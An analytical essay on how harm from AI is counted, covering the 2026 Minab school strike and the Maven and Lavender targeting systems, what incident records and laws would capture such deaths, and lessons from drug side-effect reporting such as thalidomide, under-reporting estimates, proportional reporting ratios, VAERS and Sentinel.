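On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The US military had used an AI-enabled system to help choose its targets. The victims' names are public, but people still disagree about whether to count their deaths as harm from AI.

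The number of deaths is now fairly certain, although early tolls ranged from 40 to 175. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official Iranian total from 168 to 156, after an investigation in which many victims could be identified only by DNA. The 156 were 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. (Whittington and MacRae listed fetuses among the difficult cases of standing.) Airwars (2026), which seeks an independent source for each name on a government's list, puts the minimum at 157, including 123 children. At least 95 other people were wounded. The total includes the wife and two children of Hassan Salari, a carpenter, but does not count his own loss.

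### Maven, Claude and the Pentagon's inquiry

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two by 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, officers then fed the site into Maven with other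 candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

Officials have given different accounts of the software's role at Minab. In March they told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and old satellite images. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. The accounts are compatible, because trusting software with a check it doesn't perform is a human error. But the September account gave anyone counting AI harms good reason to include Minab, which they had good reason to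 leave out in March.

Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies.

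Less is known about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

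As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the school strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, and by 11 March investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. President Trump had blamed Iran a few days earlier. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Lawmakers asked for the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

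Investigators on a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, notes that American officials never answered the mission's requests for information.

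### Lavender's reported error rate

Similar questions had arisen in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it used surveillance data to score how likely each person was to be a militant, and had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The army approved wide use of the lists after officers manually checked a sample of several hundred people and found that about 90% were correctly identified. One source said that he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

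If the remaining 10% were errors and the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked as militants. That percentage covers only the people marked, not those near them when a bomb fell. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

Suppose the army had bombed 100 marked men at home and each strike had killed 15 bystanders, the lower of the two reported limits. With an "error rate" of 10%, ten of the men would have been misidentified. That rate would include their deaths but not those of the 1,500 bystanders. The limit was a maximum, so real strikes may have killed far fewer, but an accurate system could still be used in a way that kills many civilians.

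The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it assesses the expected harm to civilians for every target and does not strike when that harm would be excessive. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to examine the sample behind the 10% figure.

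### Where a death like this would be recorded

A civilian killed in such a strike could appear in several kinds of record, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

| Record | Would it include the Minab deaths? | As what |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | Yes | At least 157 named people killed in a strike |
| Pentagon report on 2025 | No, wrong year | – |
| Pentagon report on 2026 | Not yet known | Civilian casualties |
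| AIID | They qualify | One alleged incident |
| AIM | They qualify | One incident, or several if coverage is spread out |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | No, it covers tests and internal use | – |
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | – |
| EU AI Act | No, it excludes military systems | – |

The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on civilians its operations have killed. Its report on 2025 acknowledges 153 deaths and 243 injuries, according to Zahn (2026), who argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that dozens of victims are missing. These reports are unusual in this field because nearly everyone they count is a foreigner. The law requires them to give the date, place and type of each operation, but not the software that helped choose the target. If the Minab strike appears in the report on 2026, readers won't be able to tell from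 the entry whether AI was involved.

Victims can also go uncounted because of how the military classifies them. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count for 2025 leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The Pentagon claims that no civilians died in those strikes, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026). In other cases the military denies that the strike was American. The *New York Times* documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, including the Minab school. Airwars reports that Cooper said the other 38 cases involved no American munition. Some of those strikes may have been Israeli, in which case even a complete American report would leave out their victims.

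The AIID accepts alleged harms and the AIM accepts indirect ones, so press reports are enough for Maven and Lavender to qualify. But both archives need a source that connects a particular event with AI. Maven helped with more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and reporters have examined its role in very few of them. If a strike on one of the others killed a family by mistake, their deaths would probably be recorded only as casualties of the war, if at all.

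Safety reports from AI companies mostly describe tests before release and misuse that the companies detect in their own services, so they are poorly suited to recording a strike by a military customer. A developer may not be able to see what officers ask a model to do on a classified network, and the customer may forbid the developer to publish what it does know.

The deaths at Minab far exceed the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, but they would probably still not be reportable. The law covers conduct by a model that would be murder if a human committed it, but only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and officers approved this strike. The law also exempts risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The UN mission's finding casts doubt on whether the strike was lawful, but a developer would be very unlikely to file a report in California on the grounds that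 its customer had committed a war crime.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. According to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. There is a case for this, since the law of war already requires attackers to verify targets, and the UN mission applied that rule to Minab. But the law of war has no equivalent of the Act's incident reports. The exclusion refers to AI systems, while developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties, so lawyers could argue that a developer should report a death to which its model contributed inside a military system. I doubt this argument would succeed, because the Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system.

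### When AI is one cause among several

Several failures had to coincide for the school to be hit. The database was out of date, nobody passed on the analyst's note, officers relied on Maven to notice problems, and somebody approved the strike. Torpey also reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the strike.

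If every one of these failures was necessary, each of them caused all 157 deaths. Separate counts of deaths from bad intelligence, over-reliance on AI and staff cuts would each include all 157, and adding them would give 471, three times the number of people killed. A count of deaths in which AI was one cause is still useful, but it can't be added to counts of deaths from other causes or read as the number of people who would have lived without AI.

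That second number depends on what the military would have done without AI. Outdated intelligence can cause deaths without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to choose a target in Belgrade, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people. If officers would have bombed the Minab site on the same day from the same database without Maven, the system made no difference to the deaths. But Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. With a slower process, the school might have been lower on the list, or someone might have had time to look up the school, which had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

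A third possibility is that the checks Palantir later added to Maven would have caught the error had they been in place. In that case, the system failed to prevent the deaths but did not malfunction. Minab then adds nothing to the count of AI harm if the inclusion rule requires a malfunction, and 157 deaths if any contribution is enough.

Outsiders can't narrow that range much. They would need to know what Maven displayed about the site, how it ranked the school against other targets, how long officers looked at the entry and what they believed the software had checked. The military holds most of those records. Officials' statements to reporters are a poor substitute, because the people who approved the strike have reasons to blame the software and its maker has reasons to blame the data.

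### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

A military that uses AI could kill fewer civilians per strike but more in total. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes a month, which kill 200 civilians. A new targeting system halves the deaths per strike, from 0.2 to 0.1, but also lets the air force carry out 4,000 strikes a month. The monthly total doubles to 400. Deaths per strike would have to fall by three-quarters to keep the total at 200.

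The choice of period can change a rate just as much. Minab's 157 deaths alone come to 0.16 per target when divided by the first day's 1,000 targets, but 0.012 when divided by the first month's 13,000. A true rate would have to include everyone else killed in those strikes.

Faster targeting could also save lives by ending a war sooner, though the war in Iran offers little evidence of this so far. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that most of the targets on the list had been used up, yet the fighting was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies the use of AI in war, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war isn't enough to draw a firm conclusion, particularly since nobody knows how long it would have lasted with slower targeting.

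### How AI might reduce civilian deaths

Because software doesn't tire, it can compare every target with recent satellite images, public maps and lists of schools and hospitals. At Minab, even a simple comparison might have helped. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Using AI to check those assumptions could prevent some of these deaths, but using it to automate existing procedures would repeat the same errors faster. Lewis says militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

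One way to test such features would be to run them on old target files that mix known mistakes, such as Minab and the embassy in Belgrade, with valid targets. Waymo ran a similar test when it replayed fatal crashes in a simulator. Testing on old files would show what share of the schools and hospitals the software catches and how often it raises false alarms, which matters because officers may start to ignore a system that flags everything. It would not show whether officers in a real war act on the warnings.

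That would require data on actual strikes with and without the system, against similar kinds of target and at a similar pace. Comparing the first day of a war with a quiet week a month later would reveal very little. Researchers would also need to count the dead independently, ideally by visiting sites, because the military's own records missed many of the deaths in the air war on Islamic State. They would have to publish the total numbers of strikes and deaths as well as the rate. No military has released data on AI targeting comparable to Waymo's on crashes and mileage.

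The Pentagon has been losing its ability to collect such data. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. Officials told him that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help a small team assess more claims, but if it searches only the military's own strike records, it will reject true reports for the same reason the coalition's staff did in Iraq and Syria.

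## Under-reporting of drug side effects

Drug regulators have collected reports of harm for more than sixty years, and researchers have repeatedly measured how many cases go unreported. Most countries rely on spontaneous reporting, a form of passive reporting. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused a reaction sends the regulator details of the patient, the medicine, the reaction and the dates. The regulator adds the report to a database and searches it for signals, which are combinations of a drug and a reaction that deserve investigation. If an investigation confirms a problem, the regulator may change the drug's label, restrict its use or take it off the market.

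Clinical trials are too small to replace reports of side effects. If a trial gives a drug to 3,000 patients, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will have a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000.

### Thalidomide

Spontaneous reporting became organised after the thalidomide disaster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) describes how companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often with shortened or missing limbs. Many other affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage or stillbirth, so nobody will know the true number.

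Thalidomide also harmed the patients who took it, though less than it harmed the children exposed in the womb. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the *British Medical Journal* in which Leslie Florence reported tingling feet and hands, cramps and unsteadiness in long-term users. A count limited to the people who took the drug would have included their nerve damage but left out the children.

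In 1961 two doctors, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany, independently linked thalidomide to malformations in babies. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier et al., 2018), McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that the malformation rate was up to 20% among babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% normally. He could make that comparison because he knew how many women had taken it. The reporting schemes that followed mostly collect cases without a count of how many people took the drug.

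The United States did not approve thalidomide in those years. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worried about its effects in pregnancy and about reports of nerve damage in patients. Reports of nerve damage in users therefore helped protect children from a more serious harm.

Britain set up its reporting system, the Yellow Card Scheme, in 1964, and ten countries founded the World Health Organization's (WHO) international monitoring programme in 1968. Reports of harm before birth are still rare. *Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting of Congenital Malformations* (Lausten-Thomsen, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) found reports of suspected drug-related malformations in 75 Danish children over ten years, out of about 600,000 births. There were 228 reports about these children, including 24 about one child, so counting reports instead of children would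 have tripled the number of victims counted.

That is about 0.4% of all malformations in Denmark, close to an earlier estimate that about 0.2% of malformations are associated with drug reactions. These low figures could mean that drugs seldom cause malformations, that doctors seldom make or report the connection, or both. The researchers found no new signal. For example, eight children had the same heart defect, but each of the 11 drugs named in their reports appeared in only one case.

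### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) provides the best-known estimate, based on a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checked how many had reached the ordinary reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%.

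It would be reasonable to expect doctors to report serious reactions much more often. Later articles disagree about whether the review supports this, because it gives three figures for serious reactions:

| Reactions | Median share unreported |
|---|---|
| All reactions, all 37 studies | 94% |
| All reactions, general practice | 95% |
| More serious reactions, general practice | 80% |
| More serious reactions, hospitals | 95% |
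| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs | 85% |

Chen, Faviez and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, quote only the 95%. A defender of the system could just as accurately quote the 80%. Each median comes from only five studies, so the difference between hospitals and general practice may be due to chance.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is one of the most serious drug reactions. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* that Canada's monitoring programme had received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000, or 4% of 674 cases.

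The figure of 674 is an estimate, although *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) repeats it as if it were a count. Hospitals had recorded 4,349 admissions under a diagnosis code that also covers other conditions, and the original researchers estimated that 15.5% of them were this reaction. Burn centres had treated 250 cases, and using that total instead would put the reported share at 10%. That share is probably too high, because only 14 of the 22 centres supplied numbers.

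Newer studies have found similar rates, even where the law requires health workers to report. Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, studied kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital in the first half of 2019. They used the overlap between hospital records and the national database to estimate that there had been 593 injuries, of which 6.1% had reached the database. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* cites earlier Swiss studies, which found that health workers had reported 3–12% of hospital admissions caused by side effects.

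Some hospitals report a far larger share of side effects. Aung and colleagues cite three Australian studies in which staff reported between 44% and 72% of severe skin reactions or severe allergic reactions. However, at least one of these studies counted reports to the hospitals' own systems, which are easier to make than reports to a national regulator.

### Why no single correction factor works

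Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor does not give a reliable estimate of the true number of cases, because estimates of the share that goes unreported vary widely. If a regulator has received 100 reports of a reaction and 82% of cases are missing, the true total is about 560, roughly 6 times the number reported. If 98% are missing, the total is 5,000, or 50 times the number reported. Half of the estimates in Hazell and Shakir's review fall outside the range of 82% to 98%.

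The factor also varies within a single hospital. Rey and colleagues found 454 kidney injuries in at least one of their two sources. By my calculation from their figures, staff had reported 3% of the mildest injuries and 20% of the most severe, so the right factor would be about 29 for the mildest and 5 for the most severe. Multiplying all reports by one average would overestimate the number of severe injuries and underestimate the number of mild ones.

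Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Yellow Card reports with English hospital data for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% suggests that the hospital data missed cases too, or that the two sources classified reactions differently.

The largest gap involves eye drops. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared two ways of collecting reactions to a glaucoma medicine that their company sells. Over five and a half years, the company received spontaneous reports of 75 reactions from about 195 million daily doses sold. When staff telephoned 246 Peruvian patients three times over 60 days, they found 94 reactions in 14,760 daily doses. The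 rate of reactions per daily dose was almost 17,000 times higher in the calls than in the spontaneous reports.

That factor would be useless for estimating serious harm. All 94 reactions found through the calls were mild, and 76 were eye irritation, which few people would bother to report. The spontaneous reports included two severe reactions and covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 from the calls. Telephoning a few hundred patients is a good way to measure how often common reactions occur, but it will usually miss rare ones, which are more likely to appear when millions of people use a drug.

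### Why people don't report

Doctors often don't report a side effect because they think a report would add nothing. In a survey that Aung and colleagues cite, doctors' reasons for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (76%), that it was too trivial (71%) and that they were unsure of the cause (66%). Many health workers don't know that they can report a suspected reaction without being certain of the cause. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, found other obstacles, including fear, extra work, missing forms and a lack of feedback from the regulator.

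Patients face similar obstacles. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten of them, patients didn't recognise a reaction, or didn't know that they could report it or how to do so. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. A database of patients' reports may therefore capture more of the side effects experienced by people with degrees than of those experienced by people who left school early.

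Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients of the tablets it sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. In the following 18 months, during heavy media coverage of patients' complaints, it received about 1,400, which raised the yearly rate about 2,000-fold. Some patients may have reacted badly to the new tablets, but harm almost certainly did not increase that much.

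Reports also come disproportionately from rich countries. The WHO programme had 165 members by 2019, and its database now holds more than 28 million reports. Costa and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 1% of them came from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

Reports of side effects sometimes go missing after health workers have written them. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, examined five years of records in the Ghanaian municipality of Ho and found that about 97% of suspected reactions had never reached the national centre. Nearly all of the missing cases (1,188) came from public health programmes such as deworming in schools. Health workers had sent them to the municipal health office, which didn't pass them on. If it had, Ho would have met the WHO's target of 200 reports per million people in every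 year of the study. Forwarding existing reports would probably cost less than persuading nurses to write new ones.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

A regulator with incomplete reports and no reliable count of users can still look for unusual patterns. One common method is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of one reaction to one drug, and b is the number of all other reports about that drug. The letters c and d are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs. The following figures are invented:

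| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 (c) | 199,000 (d) | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3% of reports about the new drug and 0.5% of reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 3 / 0.5 = 6. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a possible signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

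The method still works well when under-reporting affects all reactions to a drug equally. If doctors reported the new drug's reactions twice as often because it was new, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay at 6. But if a newspaper story about liver failure tripled only the reports of it, the ratio would rise to 17 without any change in the drug. A real danger could also go unnoticed because of reports about other reactions. If 4,000 people reported headaches, liver failure would fall to 0.6% of the drug's reports and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

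A ratio of 6 does not mean that the new drug makes liver failure six times as likely, and it does not measure the risk to a patient. The ratio would be 6 whether the 30 reported cases came from 10,000 people taking the drug (one in 333) or from ten million (one in 333,333).

Data on side effects can also come from patient forums. Chen and colleagues used software to search 21 million posts on French forums and found 3,443 about methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The software identified 61 possible side effects, 67% of which counted as signals. It also found people describing recreational use, which they might not have told a doctor about. But the software often misread posts, scoring only 0.57 on a scale where 1 means it found every reaction with no false identifications.

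### Mistaking reports for caused harm

Low reporting rates lead to underestimates of harm, but readers can also overestimate it by assuming that the product caused every reported harm. This has happened often with the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can submit a report to VAERS, and during the pandemic health workers had to report any death after a Covid-19 vaccination, whatever the apparent cause.

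In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a Covid-19 vaccine in the United States, about 30 a day. The number came from VAERS, the US database of health problems reported after vaccination. Some people will die soon after any vaccination by coincidence. About 140 million Americans had received at least one dose by then. At the country's ordinary death rate of just under 0.9% a year, around 23,000 people in a group that size would die each week. Even if the vaccine had no effect, far more than 3,362 people could have died within a week of a dose.

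This calculation doesn't rule out deaths caused by the vaccines. Vaccinated people were older than average, which would raise the expected number of deaths, but people close to death may not have been vaccinated, which would lower it. To find out whether vaccination raised the risk of death, researchers need to compare similar people with and without the vaccine.

Some commentators combined both mistakes by multiplying the number of reported deaths to correct for under-reporting. They often cited a 2010 report in which the American health insurer Harvard Pilgrim said that fewer than 1% of vaccine side effects are reported to VAERS. Multiplying by 100 would turn 3,362 deaths into 336,200. But the 1% figure covered side effects of every kind, and people are much more likely to report a death than a sore arm. In 1995 Rosenthal and Chen estimated that VAERS had received reports of 72% of polio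 cases caused by the oral vaccine but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

Raw reports can still reveal dangers. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six women developed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so six cases would have been too few to notice in any total of illnesses after vaccination, but these stood out because the combination is so unusual. Passive reports are much better at revealing rare, distinctive harms than at showing whether a common one, such as a heart attack, has become slightly more frequent.

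### Which remedies work

*Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions* says that letting patients report side effects has increased reporting rates, and cites a study in which patients identified possible new reactions that health workers had not reported. British patients have been able to send Yellow Cards since 2005, but only about 7% of reports in 2014 came directly from them, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*.

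Less evidence supports making reports compulsory. Reporting rates in France and Switzerland are low despite legal duties to report, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Drug Safety and Health Canada* concludes that mandatory reporting doesn't seem to improve rates. A duty is hard to enforce when nobody else knows that the doctor saw a reaction. It may work better for drug companies, which have staff to process reports and can lose their licences if they don't comply.

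The FDA's Sentinel system, a form of active surveillance, uses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of Americans, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report a side effect. The insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's analysis on it and send back summary results. Prescriptions show who received a drug and when, and diagnoses show who later became ill, so researchers can calculate how often a drug's users become ill and compare that with the rate for another drug.

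Sentinel's pilot programme showed how this can correct a misleading signal. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received far more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, an older drug that also causes bleeding. Doctors may simply have been more likely to report bleeding when the drug was new. In 2012 the FDA used the pilot to compare new users of both drugs and found that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran.

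Active surveillance sometimes agrees with spontaneous reports. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* found close agreement between spontaneous reports in Germany and a study of patients in hospital emergency departments, but it notes that such studies cost too much to expand widely. Existing records are cheaper to use, though they miss people without insurance and reactions too mild for a doctor's visit. They can also miss children harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, as happened with thalidomide, unless somebody links the mother's prescriptions to the child's diagnosis.

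### AI medical devices

The closest equivalent for AI is the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, which includes software that reads scans or predicts illness. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

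In *More than Algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, on devices that use machine learning. Only 16% described harm, and another 66% described hazards that could have caused it. In 82%, the problem was in the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% of reports involved mistakes in how people used the devices, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of faults in the device.

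So few reports do not show that the devices are safe. A radiologist can see that an image is blurred, but if the software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, there is nothing to report until the patient becomes ill. Even then, people may not connect the late diagnosis with the software. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) studied reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging their safety and effectiveness.

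In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", the continuous monitoring of medical algorithms for safety, effectiveness and fairness, by analogy with drug monitoring. A study published that year by Andrew Wong and colleagues shows what this could involve. They tested a tool made by the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by comparing its warnings with diagnoses from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the tool before using it. The comparison let the researchers measure the tool's failures without waiting for a nurse or patient to report one.

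### AI outside medicine

The proportional reporting ratio could be useful for AI incidents because it doesn't require the number of users, which companies often keep secret. An archive could compare the share of one chatbot's entries that concern self-harm with the share for all other chatbots. But the method also needs reports of ordinary failures, and news archives contain few of them. If journalists covered one chatbot only when it was linked to suicide, but covered every kind of mistake by its rivals, the first chatbot's ratio would be high even if it was no more dangerous. Software also changes more often than drugs do, so reports about a chatbot in January and June may concern two quite different models under the same name.

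Active surveillance would be even harder. A pharmacy records who received which drug, the dose and the date, and a hospital records diagnoses under standard codes. Most uses of AI have neither record. A chatbot company has logs of who used its product but doesn't know which users later went to hospital, and the hospital usually doesn't know what its patients had asked a chatbot. Linking the two sets of records would require strong privacy protections and would still miss anyone a user attacked, unless investigators recorded the connection.

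Even a chatbot company's logs are no help in finding harm to people who never use the system. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her application, and there is no standard code for a job she should have got. Employers and public agencies could create part of the missing record by noting in each file which system they used, its version and what it recommended. In the Dutch benefits scandal, such notes would have shown which parents the risk model had selected. Auditors would still have had to work out which of those parents officials would have investigated without the model.
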